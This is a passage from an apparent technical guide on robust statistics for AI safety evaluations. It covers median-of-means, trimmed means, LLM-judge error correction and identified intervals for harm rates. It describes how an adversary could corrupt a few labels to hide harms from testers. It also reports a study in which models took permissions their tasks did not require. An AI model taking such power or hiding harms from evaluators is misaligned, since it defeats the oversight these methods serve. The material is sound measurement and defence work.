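*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives a short proof that assumes only independent scores with finite variance σ². Let n scores be split into k blocks of m = n/k each.

1. Each block average has mean μ and standard deviation σ/√m.
2. Chebyshev's inequality says that any quantity lands more than two standard deviations from its mean at most a quarter of the time. Call a block bad if its average is more than 2σ/√m from μ. Each block is bad with probability at most 1/4.
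3. If the median is more than 2σ/√m from μ, at least half of the blocks must be bad.
4. The blocks are independent, so the number of bad blocks behaves at worst like the number of heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of k/2 or more heads is at most e^(−k/8).
5. Setting k = 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, makes this probability at most δ. Since m = n/k, the error is then at most 2σ√(k/n), or

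σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ.

At 95% confidence, δ is 5% and the formula gives 24 blocks. Reducing δ increases the error only slightly because the error grows with the square root of log(1/δ).

The ordinary mean is much less reliable at high confidence. With finite variance alone, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees an error of at most σ/√(nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ, and Lugosi and Mendelson note that this is essentially the best possible bound. For example, suppose a score of σ√(n/δ) occurs with probability δ/n per response. It appears in the sample with probability about δ, and one appearance moves the mean by σ/√(nδ).

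This table compares the bounds for 10,000 scores, in units of σ. The last column gives the error of the ordinary mean when the data follow a bell curve.

| δ | Ordinary mean, any finite variance | Median-of-means, any finite variance | Ordinary mean, Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.045 | 0.098 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| 0.005% | 1.4 | 0.18 | 0.041 |

At 95% confidence (δ = 5%), the ordinary mean has a tighter error bound than median-of-means. Median-of-means has the tighter bound only when δ is below about 0.6%, so a tester who publishes a single average gains little from this theorem. But a tester who publishes 1,000 averages, and wants a 95% chance that all of them are within their bounds, needs a δ of about 0.005% for each. At that δ, the median-of-means bound is roughly one-eighth the size of the ordinary mean's.

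No method can improve much on an error of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n), because a sample can miss the extreme values. Lugosi and Mendelson compare two distributions that give a score of 0 except with a small probability p, when one gives c and the other gives −c. If p = log(2/δ)/(2n), a sample has at least a 2δ chance of containing only zeros, in which case the tester can't tell which distribution it came from. With 10,000 responses and δ = 5%, p is about one in 5,400, and a catastrophe that common would be absent from about 16% of such samples.

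The number of blocks depends on δ, so the tester has to choose a confidence level first. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that with finite variance alone, no single estimate can have a bound of this order at every confidence level. If the scores also have a finite third moment, a block count of up to the order of √n works for a wide range of levels. Median-of-means is less precise than the ordinary mean on well-behaved data. If the number of blocks grows but stays well below √n, its variance approaches π/2 times that of the mean, so the tester needs about 57% more scores for the same precision.

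### How many blocks do corrupted scores require?

Suppose an adversary sees all n clean scores and changes εn of them. Each score belongs to one block, so at most εn block averages change. Using more than 2εn blocks therefore keeps the changed blocks in the minority. With 10,000 scores and ε = 1%, that means more than 200 blocks, each with fewer than 50 scores.

The same count explains why part of the error remains in large samples. A block must hold fewer than 1/(2ε) scores, however many the tester collects, so the standard deviation of a block average can't fall below σ√(2ε).

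Depersin and Lecué (2021), in *On the robustness to adversarial corruption and to heavy-tailed data*, point out that if an adversary chooses the largest values to change, the remaining values may no longer be independent. De Juan and Mazuelas avoid this problem by analyzing the block averages as they were before the attack. Changing εn averages can move the median by at most εn places in their original order, so the error depends only on the spacing between the clean averages near the middle.

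For scores with finite variance, de Juan and Mazuelas set the number of blocks to the larger of two quantities, each rounded up:

k = max { log(2/δ)/(1/2 − 1/γ)², γεn }, where 2 < γ ≤ 2.5

The first quantity protects against unlucky draws of clean data and the second against corruption. The error is at most a constant times σ(√(log(2/δ)/n) + √ε), for any ε up to 0.4. With 10,000 scores, ε = 1%, δ = 5% and γ = 2.5, the two quantities are 369 and 250, so the tester uses 369 blocks of 27 scores and leaves 37 scores unused.

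The constant in the theorem is about 135 at γ = 2.5, which gives a useless bound of 16σ. An intermediate step in the proof gives a much better one:

error ≤ σ / √( m [1/2 − √(log(2/δ)/(2k)) − εm] )

With the same blocks, this bound is 0.48σ. In large samples with a small ε, it is lowest at four blocks per corrupted score, where it equals 4σ√ε, or 0.4σ at ε = 1%. The best possible worst-case error at 1% contamination is therefore between the 0.05σ lower limit found earlier and about 0.4σ. In the severity example, σ is about 10, so 0.4σ is about 4 points, compared with a measured mean of 0.11.

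De Juan and Mazuelas also work out how the remaining error depends on the clean data and whether any other method could achieve a better order of error.

| Clean scores | Number of blocks | Remaining error of median-of-means | Best possible order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | about γεn | √ε | Yes |
| Infinite variance, finite moment of order 1 + r | about γεn | ε^(r/(1+r)) | Yes |
| Sub-Gaussian | about ε^(2/3)n | ε^(2/3) | No |
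| Symmetric, with condition below | a fixed share of n | ε | Yes |

The entries omit constants and the measure of spread. The first two rows assume the sample is large enough that γεn is the larger term in the formula for k.

Median-of-means is less accurate than the best methods on sub-Gaussian data because the error from corruption grows with block size, while the error from skewed scores shrinks. With m scores per block, corruption shifts the median by about σε√m, and skew makes the median of the block averages differ from the mean by about σ/m. The two errors balance at about ε^(−2/3) scores per block, where each is about σε^(2/3). At ε = 1%, that means about 22 scores per block and an error of the order of 0.05σ, against 0.02σ for the best methods.

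De Juan and Mazuelas prove that no block count achieves an error of smaller order than ε^(2/3) across sub-exponential distributions, whose tails can be as heavy as those of an exponential distribution. For sub-Gaussian data, they show the same limit by simulation, using 10 million scores drawn from one half of a bell curve. Partial symmetry improves the order to ε^(s/(s+1)) when the first s moments of a sub-Gaussian distribution match those of a bell curve.

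The last row of the table covers symmetric distributions with finite variance whose block averages are dense enough near the centre. Normal distributions qualify, as do some heavy-tailed ones, such as Student's t. Severity scores don't, because most are zero and the rest form a tail on one side. The differences between two similar models' scores on the same prompts may be closer to symmetric.

No single block count gives the best guarantee in every row. If the tester uses the count for finite variance, an adversary can cause an error of order √ε on any distribution with a finite third moment, even a bell curve. The tester therefore has to judge how heavy the tails are before choosing the number of blocks, and a sample that happens to miss the extremes can make the tails look lighter than they are.

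The simulations include the attack that matters most for safety, in which the adversary replaces the largest scores with copies of the smallest. The error of median-of-means followed the predicted rates on a million scores from heavy-tailed Pareto distributions, one with finite variance and one without.

### Three alternatives

The *trimmed mean* removes the t largest and t smallest scores and averages the rest. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, choose

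t = εn + log(4/δ),

with the first term rounded down and the second rounded up. With 10,000 scores, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the tester removes 105 from each end. They prove that this choice reaches the best possible order for finite or infinite variance, and the same t takes advantage of lighter tails when the data have them. The tester therefore doesn't have to guess how heavy the tails are, as with median-of-means. An upper limit on ε is still necessary.

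*Catoni's estimator* keeps every score but limits its pull. The ordinary mean is the value y at which the differences Xᵢ − y add up to zero. Catoni instead solves

Σ ψ(a(Xᵢ − y)) = 0,

where ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x). A scaled difference of 100 pulls on the answer with a force of about 8.5 instead of 100. The setting a determines how soon this damping begins, and its best value is close to √(2 log(1/δ)/(nσ²)). The tester must therefore know σ or an upper limit for it. *Berry-Esseen Bounds and Moderate Deviations for Catoni-Type Robust Estimation* (2026) describes the setting as inconvenient to choose when the variance is unknown.

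Minsker shows that Catoni's estimator and median-of-means belong to one family of estimators, which average the scores in blocks and then reduce the influence of averages that lie far from the rest. With one score per block and damping only for distant values, the estimator behaves like Catoni's. With large blocks and damping that starts close to the center, it behaves like median-of-means. If the scores have a finite moment of order somewhat above two, a wide range of block sizes and damping thresholds works about equally well.

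*Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ* (Lee and Valiant, 2020) gives a three-step estimator that achieves the best possible constant even when the variance is unknown.

1. Calculate a first guess κ by median-of-means with log(1/δ) blocks.
2. Give each score a discard fraction min(a(Xᵢ − κ)², 1), choosing a so that the fractions add up to log(1/δ)/3.
3. Replace the discarded fraction of each score with κ, and take the mean.

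At 95% confidence, the fractions that the estimator discards add up to about one score. If a single score lies far beyond all the others, nearly all of the discarded total comes from that score. On bell-curve data, the estimator discards a small fraction of each of many scores.

The table compares all four methods on scores with finite variance. L is the constant in the error bound Lσ√(log(1/δ)/n) on clean data, ignoring small differences inside the logarithm.

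| Method | What the tester must supply | Constant L | Largest ε with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median-of-means | δ, a limit on ε | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| Trimmed mean | δ, a limit on ε | 13.7, or near 1.4 with a higher moment and a large sample | just under 0.5 in large samples |
| Catoni | δ, σ or a limit on it, a limit on ε | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| Lee–Valiant | δ | 1.4 | none |

De Juan and Mazuelas give a limit of 0.13 for the trimmed mean, but that limit applies to Lugosi and Mendelson's version, described earlier. They also note that Catoni's tolerance shrinks as tails get heavier, to 0.26 at r = 0.5 and 0.16 at r = 0.1, while the tolerance of median-of-means stays at 0.4. These differences matter little in practice, since a tester who suspected that a quarter of the scores were false would collect new ones.

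The trimmed mean also has an advantage for everyday use. Oliveira and colleagues show that the mean and standard deviation of the trimmed scores give confidence intervals of nearly the usual length when the sample is large and clean and some moment above the second is finite. They concede that their explicit bounds require impractically large samples.

### Does protection against adversaries also cover heavy tails?

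*Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* proves that any deterministic estimator that is robust to adversarial corruption is also robust to heavy tails. If the estimator gives an acceptable answer with probability at least 90% even after an adversary changes a fixed share ε of the data, then on n clean samples it fails with probability at most e^(−cn), where c does not depend on n.

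The proof considers all the clean datasets that could have arisen. At least 90% of them are safe, meaning that the estimator's answer stays acceptable however the adversary changes εn values. A classical result on independent data implies that all but an exponentially small share of datasets differ from some safe dataset in at most εn values. An adversary could have produced any of these from a safe dataset, so the estimator must give an acceptable answer on them too. The condition on random numbers is necessary because an estimator designed to fail at random 5% of the time could still meet the 90% requirement.

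The reverse is false, since an estimator can handle heavy-tailed data well and still fail against an adversary. The Lee–Valiant estimator has an excellent guarantee for heavy-tailed data, but at 95% confidence it discards only about one score's worth of data. If an adversary adds two equally enormous scores, about half of each survives, and the adversary can make the estimate arbitrarily high. For estimating many means together, the same paper proves that some optimal heavy-tailed estimators become safe against an adversary only if an earlier step removes almost all of the harmful outliers.

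### When the extreme score is real

The severity example contains 9,900 scores of 0, 99 of 1 and one of 1,000. Suppose all of them are correct. The methods give very different averages at 95% confidence.

| Method | Estimated average severity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 0.110 |
| Catoni, told that σ = 10 | 0.084 |
| Catoni, told that σ = 0.1 | 0.014 |
| Median-of-means, 24 blocks | about 0.010 |
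| Lee–Valiant | 0.010 |
| Trimmed mean, 5 removed from each end | 0.010 |
| Median-of-means allowing for ε = 1%, 369 blocks | 0 |
| Trimmed mean allowing for ε = 1%, 105 removed from each end | 0 |

Most of the robust estimates leave out the catastrophe almost entirely, and the last two leave out all 100 harmful responses. These omissions don't violate any guarantees. With σ = 10, the clean-data bound for median-of-means allows an error of nearly 1, far more than its error of 0.1 here. Catoni's estimator keeps most of the catastrophe only if the tester sets σ = 10, and a tester would choose that value only after deciding that such catastrophes are possible.

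For median-of-means, the cut-off is easy to calculate. If an event occurs with frequency q, more than half of the blocks will contain none unless each block holds at least about 0.7/q scores. The size of the event's score then has no effect on the median. Protection against corruption keeps blocks below 1/(2ε) scores, so the estimate ignores the severity of any event rarer than about 1.4ε, however much data the tester collects. At ε = 1%, that covers everything rarer than about one response in 70. Even with no allowance for corruption, counting a one-in-10,000 catastrophe with 24 blocks takes about 170,000 responses. (Median-of-means has a related problem with rare yes-or-no labels.)

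Someone has to read the response to tell whether a score of 1,000 is false. Extreme scores are few, so the tester can set a threshold in advance, send every response above it for trusted labels, and correct or remove the false scores. Confirmed scores should stay in the estimate at full weight. The tester can average the scores below the threshold and report the confirmed extremes separately. One confirmed catastrophe in 10,000 responses contributes 0.1 to the average severity, with a 95% interval from about 0.003 to 0.56. The interval is wide because one event isn't enough to estimate the rate of catastrophes precisely.

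The tester has to recheck randomly chosen low scores to find catastrophes that a judge or an insider has scored as zero, because checking high scores doesn't reveal them. If each hidden catastrophe has a severity of 1,000, keeping their possible contribution below 0.1 requires showing that fewer than one in 10,000 low-scored responses hides one. At 95% confidence, this takes about 30,000 rechecks that find none, which is three times the number of responses in the test.

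## Do robust estimators help when labels are only yes or no?

Robust estimators offer little protection when labels are only yes or no. Every label is 0 or 1, so a false "harmful" label looks the same as a true one and can't be detected as an outlier. Simply taking the share of outputs labeled harmful already gives an error within a constant factor of the best possible. Median-of-means can do much worse, and when harms are rare, it typically gives an estimate of zero. A tester learns more by calculating the range of harm rates consistent with the labels, which depends on ε and on whether the corruption can target harmful outputs.

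### The plain average is already optimal

Bateni and Dalalyan study data on the *probability simplex*, the set of lists of k non-negative numbers that add up to 1. A label with k possible values becomes such a list if the tester writes 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the others. With yes-or-no labels, "harmful" is (1, 0) and "harmless" is (0, 1), and averaging the lists gives the share of each label. They measure error by total variation distance, which for two categories is the gap between the estimated harm rate and the true one.

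They prove that the expected error of the plain average is at most

√(s/n) + 2ε,

where s is the number of categories that can occur. The bound holds even under adversarial contamination. They also prove that no estimator has a worst-case error of smaller order than √(s/n) + ε, even under Huber's weaker model and even when the tester knows ε. For a fixed number of categories, the minimax rate is therefore n^(−1/2) + ε, and the plain average attains it. The lower bound assumes at least three categories, but its proof compares distributions that differ in only two, so the same argument covers yes-or-no labels.

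For two categories, a direct calculation gives an error bound with smaller constants than the general formula. Changing one of n labels moves the flagged share by 1/n, so changing a fraction ε of them moves it by at most ε. With 10,000 responses, a true rate of 1% and ε = 1%, the expected error is at most about 1.1 percentage points, of which 0.1 is sampling error. The general formula gives a bound of 3.4 points.

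Robust methods limit the influence of distant values, but a yes-or-no label can only be 0 or 1, so its influence is already limited. Guarantees for finite-variance data don't account for this limit, so they can be far too pessimistic. At a harm rate of 20%, the standard deviation σ of a label is 0.4. If a fraction ε = 1% of labels is corrupted, the finite-variance floor of σ√ε is 4 percentage points, but the corruption can move the plain average by at most 1 point.

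### Which harm rates fit the labels?

Suppose the tester has unlimited labels, and a share q of them say "harmful". Under Huber contamination, if a share r of the corrupted labels are "harmful", then

q = (1 − ε)θ + εr, so θ = (q − εr)/(1 − ε).

The tester doesn't know r, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in these two extremes gives

(q − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ θ ≤ q/(1 − ε).

Now suppose an adversary can replace any labels they like, up to a share ε. Let f be the share of outputs with a false "harmful" label and h the share with a false "harmless" label. Then θ = q − f + h, and f + h is at most ε, so

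q − ε ≤ θ ≤ q + ε.

Both ranges are cut off at 0 and 1. They are *identified intervals*, meaning they contain every harm rate compatible with the observed labels and the stated assumptions. If the share of corrupted labels is below ε, the true rate still lies inside both intervals, so knowing an upper limit on that share is enough.

With q = 2% and ε = 1%, the interval is about 1.01% to 2.02% under Huber contamination and 1% to 3% under arbitrary replacement. The intervals differ mainly at the upper end. Huber contamination affects outputs regardless of their content, so it reaches only about 1% of the harmful ones and can hide at most 0.02 percentage points of harm. An adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt can target only harmful outputs and hide a full percentage point. A tester who wants to know how bad a model might be therefore needs to ask whether the corruption could be targeted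 at harmful outputs.

Under arbitrary replacement, no method has a smaller worst-case error than the plain flagged share. True rates of 1% and 3% can both produce a flagged share of 2%, and any estimate is at least 1 point away from one of them. Under Huber contamination, the tester can do better by reporting the middle of the interval, about 1.52%. This roughly halves the largest possible error, from 0.99 to 0.51 points, but the error is still of the same order.

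Both intervals come from a working paper, Horowitz and Manski (1992), *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, which *Econometrica* published as Manski and Horowitz (1995), *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. Horowitz and Manski call it *contaminated sampling* when errors occur independently of the true values, and *corrupted sampling* when errors may depend on them. They prove that both intervals are tight, meaning that ruling out any value inside them would require more information.

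Their example uses US household incomes in 1989. The Census Bureau had filled in missing answers with its own estimates, and Horowitz and Manski calculate from its documentation that this affected at most 12.1% of households. In the published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. If missing answers were unrelated to income, the true share was between 44.8% and 58.6%. Without that assumption, it was between 39.4% and 63.6%. The survey covered about 60,000 households, so sampling error was about 0.2 points, and a larger survey would hardly have narrowed either range.

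Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, contrasts Horowitz and Manski's approach with robust statistics. Before collecting data, robust statisticians look for an estimator that errors will not change much. Horowitz and Manski start from the data in hand and ask which values remain possible. If a tester sees a flagged share of 2% and accepts a 1% limit on corruption, the harm rate cannot be zero.

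With a finite sample, the tester can replace q with the observed share and then allow for sampling error. If 200 of 10,000 responses are flagged and up to 1% of labels may have been replaced arbitrarily, the 95% range is about 0.8% to 3.4%. Most of that width comes from the possible corruption.

### Limits on a judge's errors

The same intervals apply when a judge's errors are not adversarial. *Skip Sequencing* (Manski and Molinari, 2008) derives them for survey answers by assuming limits on misclassification. If at most a share ε of all labels are wrong, the harm rate lies within ε of q. If the judge correctly labels at least 1 − ε of the harmful outputs and at least 1 − ε of the harmless ones, the narrower Huber interval applies. At ε = 1%, this requires a TPR of at least 99% and an FPR of at most 1%.

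Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, set separate limits for the two error rates of a language model used as a judge. If the TPR is at least a and the FPR is at most b, then

(q − b)/(1 − b) ≤ θ ≤ q/a.

The judge in the first example, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, flagged 1.89% of responses when the true harm rate was 1%. A tester who knew only that the TPR was at least 90% and the FPR at most 1% could conclude that the harm rate was between 0.90% and 2.10%.

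Chen and colleagues prove that no estimator can narrow this interval using yes-or-no labels alone, because the share of flags fully describes their distribution. Graded scores can sometimes narrow it, because the shape of their distribution rules out some harm rates that the average alone would allow.

Estimating the harm rate requires some outside limit on the label errors. Chen and colleagues show that without one, any harm rate from 0 to 100% fits any set of labels, because the judge's flags might be unrelated to harm. A method that always reports an interval and guarantees 95% coverage without such a limit must report the entire range from 0 to 100% in at least 90% of samples.

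It also helps to know which labels are bad. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) applies the Horowitz–Manski bounds to a choice between two treatments with yes-or-no outcomes, when the decision-maker knows which outcomes are unusable. The interval for the difference between treatments is then as wide as the two unusable shares added together. If a developer compares two versions of a model and knows which 1% of each version's labels are bad, the interval is 2 points wide. If the bad labels could be anywhere, it is 4 points wide. In that case, flagged shares of 2% and 3% are compatible with a true difference anywhere from −1 to +3 points, so the version that looks worse might be safer.

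### Why do median-of-means and trimming fail?

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful and someone adds 100 false flags, so that the true rate is 1% and the flagged share is 2%. The tester allows for ε = 1% and wants 95% confidence. With γ = 2.5, the recipe of de Juan and Mazuelas gives 369 blocks of 27 labels. Before the corruption, the chance that a block contains no harmful response is

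0.99²⁷ ≈ 76%.

More than half of the block averages are therefore zero, so their median is also zero. After the false flags are added and the tester shuffles the labels, about 58% of blocks still contain no flag. The median-of-means estimate of the harm rate is zero both with and without the false flags.

The average of a block of 27 labels can only be 0, 1/27, 2/27 and so on. With this recipe, median-of-means gives zero until the flagged share reaches about 2.5%, then jumps to 1/27, or 3.7%. If the adversary knew the blocks in advance, they could usually cause that jump by putting each false flag in a different empty block. Block size matters just as much. With 250 blocks of 40, which still have a guarantee at this confidence level, the same 200 flags would almost always give an estimate of 2.5%.

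The estimate of zero doesn't violate the theorem. At a true rate of 1%,

σ = √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0995, so σ√ε ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1 percentage point. The permitted order of error is as large as the harm rate itself. With the constants included, the bound for 369 blocks is 0.48σ, or 4.8 points. A tester who ignored the labels and always reported zero would satisfy that bound for every harm rate up to about 19%.

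Trimming has a similar problem. In the version by Lugosi and Mendelson, with N labels in each half of the sample, the share beyond each cut-off is

8ε + 12 log(4/δ)/N,

which is about 9% here. Only 2% of labels are flags, so both cut-offs are zero and every flag becomes a zero. The method would report zero for almost any flagged share below 9%. Its guarantee allows an error of about 3σ, or 30 percentage points.

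The trimmed mean of Oliveira and colleagues is gentler. It removes 105 flags and 105 unflagged labels, leaving 95 flags among 9,790 labels, for an estimate of 0.97%. That is almost exactly right in this example, but only because all the corrupted labels are false alarms. The same 200 flags could also all be correct, or could be what remains after an adversary has hidden 100 harms. The table shows each method's error in the three cases, in percentage points.

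| What happened | True rate | Plain share (2%) | Median-of-means (0%) | Trimmed mean, Lugosi and Mendelson (0%) | Trimmed mean, 105 from each end (0.97%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 1% | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.03 |
| All labels correct | 2% | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1.03 |
| 100 hidden harms | 3% | −1 | −3 | −3 | −2.03 |

Every row has the same labels, so no estimator can tell the cases apart. The plain share has the smallest worst-case error because it lies in the middle of the possible rates. Removing 105 labels from each end subtracts about ε from the flagged share, as if any corrupted labels were false alarms. In a safety test, hidden harms are usually the more serious possibility.

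An estimate of zero is also impossible under the tester's own assumptions, since both identified intervals start at about 1%. Horowitz and Manski call point estimation "especially pernicious" when the estimate can converge to a value outside the feasible range. They add that the most common robust estimators avoid this fault because they apply the formula that defines the quantity of interest to the observed distribution, which could itself be the true distribution. The plain share of flags avoids the fault in this way, but median-of-means does not when the blocks are small. More data doesn't help, because protecting against 1% corruption requires every block to have fewer than 50 labels.

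Robust estimators resist false alarms about a very safe model. If the true rate is 0.01% and someone adds false flags to 1% of the responses, the plain share of flagged responses is about 1.01%. Median-of-means gives zero, which is close to the truth, but it would also give zero if those flags were real and the true rate were about 1%.

Horowitz and Manski conclude that it is more natural to estimate the bounds than a single number the data cannot determine. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives similar advice for judges, recommending a set of possible values instead of a corrected point estimate when the trusted labels do not cover the system under test.

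### When corruption is as common as harm

The effect of a 1% limit on corruption depends on how common harm is. The table gives the identified intervals at ε = 1%.

| Flagged share | Huber contamination | Arbitrary replacement | Highest possible rate under replacement, relative to the flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.2% to 20.2% | 19% to 21% | 1.05 times |
| 2% | 1.01% to 2.02% | 1% to 3% | 1.5 times |
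| 1% | 0% to 1.01% | 0% to 2% | 2 times |
| 0.1% | 0% to 0.101% | 0% to 1.1% | 11 times |

Once ε reaches q, the lower end of both intervals is zero, because every flag could be false. Horowitz and Manski call the level of corruption at which a bound becomes uninformative the *identification breakdown* point. For a yes-or-no share, it is the smaller of q and 1 − q, so it is 2% when the flagged share is 2%. The guarantee for median-of-means extends to ε = 40%, but that doesn't mean the labels can establish that any harm occurred.

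Many real harm rates are well below plausible levels of corruption. Horowitz and Manski quote a textbook's estimate that routine data commonly contain 1–10% gross errors. Meta reported that adult nudity made up around 0.1% of views on Instagram, so if even 1% of the labels were wrong, the true rate could be zero.

Manski and Molinari use a 1990 survey of older men in the United States, in which 7.3% reported needing help with bathing or showering. Reliability studies of similar questions suggested error shares of up to 17% in one case and 36% in another. For illustration, Manski and Molinari assume that at most 25% of the answers were wrong, so the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 32.3%. If they instead assume that at least 75% of the men who needed help and at least 75% of those who didn't answered correctly, the upper end falls to 9.7%, but the lower end stays at zero.

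An adversary who wants to hide harm can do so by corrupting an even smaller share of labels than these survey errors affect. Making a harm rate of θ look like zero takes false labels on only a share θ of the data, as long as the adversary can choose which labels to change. Huber contamination can't do this because it corrupts labels at random. At a true rate of 1%, the adversary needs 100 false labels in 10,000. In OpenAI's test on 100,000 conversations, a harm with a rate of 0.003% would occur about three times, so about three false labels could hide it.

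Zero flags is therefore much weaker evidence of a low harm rate when someone could have targeted the labels. With 10,000 correctly labelled responses and no flags, the harm rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. If an adversary may have replaced 1% of the labels, the rate could be as high as 1% or slightly more. More labels can reduce the sampling error, but they can't bring the upper limit below ε, the fraction of labels the adversary may have replaced.

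Total variation distance hides this problem because it counts an error of 1 percentage point the same at every harm rate. Bateni and Dalalyan also study the *Hellinger distance*, which compares the square roots of probabilities and so gives more weight to errors in small probabilities. By this measure, mistaking a rate of 1% for zero is about ten times as serious as mistaking 51% for 50%. The minimax rate becomes √(s/n) + √ε, and the plain average attains it too.

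Much less corruption is enough to worsen the order of the error when it is measured in Hellinger distance than in total variation distance. In total variation distance, the error stays of the same order as with clean data up to about √(sn) corrupted labels, or roughly 140 in a sample of 10,000. In Hellinger distance, the limit is of order s, or only a couple of labels for a yes-or-no question, however large the sample.

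To estimate a rare harm rate, the tester has to compare ε with θ. If the true rate is about 0.1% and the tester wants to limit the error from corruption to a tenth of that, ε can be at most 0.01%, or one label in 10,000. As with hidden catastrophes, showing that ε is this small takes about 30,000 random rechecks that find no errors. Those rechecked labels would include about 30 harmful responses, enough to estimate the harm rate directly to within roughly 40%, without any assumption about ε.

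## Can random label errors be measured and corrected?

Random label errors can be measured and corrected if the tester has correct trusted labels for a random sample of the same model's outputs. Comparing these with the judge's labels gives an estimate of the judge's average error, which the tester can subtract from the judge's harm rate. But the correction adds variance. When harm is rare, a corrected estimate based on thousands of judge labels can be less precise than a count of the harmful outputs in the trusted sample. The judge's false positive rate matters most in this case because nearly all outputs are harmless.

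### Undoing the distortion

When a judge's errors are random, the share of outputs that it flags in an unlimited sample is

q = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ) = FPR + J × θ,

where J is Youden's J. Solving for θ gives

θ = (q − FPR) / J.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978, and statisticians call it the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*. In the running example, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% flagged 1.89% of responses. The corrected rate is (1.89% − 1%) / 0.89 = 1%, which is the true rate.

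Dividing by J also magnifies the noise. If the tester knows both error rates exactly and has n judge labels, the variance of the corrected estimate is

q(1 − q) / (nJ²).

With 10,000 labels, the standard error in the example is 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for perfect labels. Worse judges increase the standard error much more. With an FPR of 10%, it is 0.39 points at a TPR of 90% (J = 0.8), 0.61 points at J = 0.5 and 1.5 points at J = 0.2, which is larger than the harm rate itself.

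Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that epidemiologists derived the 1/J² growth years ago. A 2003 analysis found that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. Fiedler recommends reporting J, with a confidence interval, alongside any corrected figure. In one of Fiedler's tests, two language models judged answers to biology questions from Google's Gemma 3 12B. The judges' estimated J values were only 0.09 and 0.18, and the Rogan–Gladen intervals for Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

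### Five harmful cases

Testers rarely know the judge's TPR and FPR, so they have to estimate them from trusted labels. At a harm rate of 1%, a random sample of 500 responses contains only about five harmful ones. If the judge flags all five, the estimated TPR is 100%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 100%. About one in 150 such samples contains no harmful responses, so the tester can't estimate the TPR from it.

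The poor estimate of the TPR is not the main problem, though. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate when the trusted labels include m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless outputs:

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / J²

The TPR term is multiplied by θ², which is tiny when harm is rare. With 10,000 judge labels and 500 trusted labels, uncertainty about the FPR makes up 84% of the variance, and uncertainty about the TPR only 8%. The judge is expected to wrongly flag about five of the 495 harmless responses. If it flags ten, the estimated FPR rises to 2% and the corrected harm rate becomes negative. A negative estimate occurs about 3% of the time and is usually reported as zero.

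The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.54 points. The tester would get a more precise estimate, with a standard error of 0.44 points, by ignoring the judge and dividing the number of harmful responses in the trusted sample by 500.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge beats trusted labels alone, assuming unlimited judge labels. If the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs, then by their formula its accuracy must be at least 85.4% when the harm rate is 50%, and at least 99.04% when the harm rate is 1%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, and none was accurate enough for its task. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

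Adding more harmful examples to the trusted set doesn't help much. If half of the 500 trusted labels are for harmful outputs, the tester can estimate the TPR well but has only 250 harmless outputs for estimating the FPR, and the standard error rises to 0.72 points. Lee and colleagues' suggested rule for dividing the labels gives about 16 harmless outputs for each harmful one here. That brings the standard error back to 0.54 points, about the same as with a random sample.

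A recent safety test illustrates how much a corrected rate can depend on missed cases. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, gave seven models Linux administration tasks and used a judge to look for power-seeking, such as taking permissions that the task did not require. The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers rejected 11 of those flags. The reviewers also checked a sample of unflagged tasks and agreed with the judge every time, so Azarm and colleagues assumed that it had missed no cases among the 2,749 unflagged tasks. This gives a TPR of 100% and an estimated FPR of 11 in 2,760, or 0.4%. With these values, the Rogan–Gladen correction lowers the overall rate from 1.82% to 1.43%, which equals the 40 confirmed cases divided by 2,800.

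Azarm and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations. If the reviewers had checked 300 random unflagged tasks and found no power-seeking, they could have said with 95% confidence that at most 1% of unflagged tasks contained it. At 1%, there would be about 27 more cases, and the overall rate would rise to 2.4%.

### Correcting the average instead of the judge

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) doesn't require an estimate of the TPR or FPR. The tester takes the share of outputs that the judge flags and subtracts the judge's average error on the trusted sample:

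θ̂ = (1/n) Σ Ŷᵢ + (1/m) Σ (Yⱼ − Ŷⱼ)

Here Ŷ is the judge's label and Y is the trusted label, and both are 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The first sum covers n outputs that only the judge has labelled, and the second covers m outputs with both labels.

Suppose five of the 500 trusted responses are harmful, and the judge flags four of those five and six harmless ones. It flags ten responses instead of five, which overstates the harm rate in this sample by 1 percentage point. PPI subtracts this excess from the flagged share of 1.89% and gives 0.89%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate from the same data is 0.86%.

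PPI is unbiased however bad the judge is, and the proof is short.

1. The n outputs are random draws from the model's outputs, so the first average has an expected value of q, whatever q is.
2. The m trusted outputs are random draws from the same distribution. Each has an expected true label of θ and an expected judge label of q, so the second average has an expected value of θ − q.
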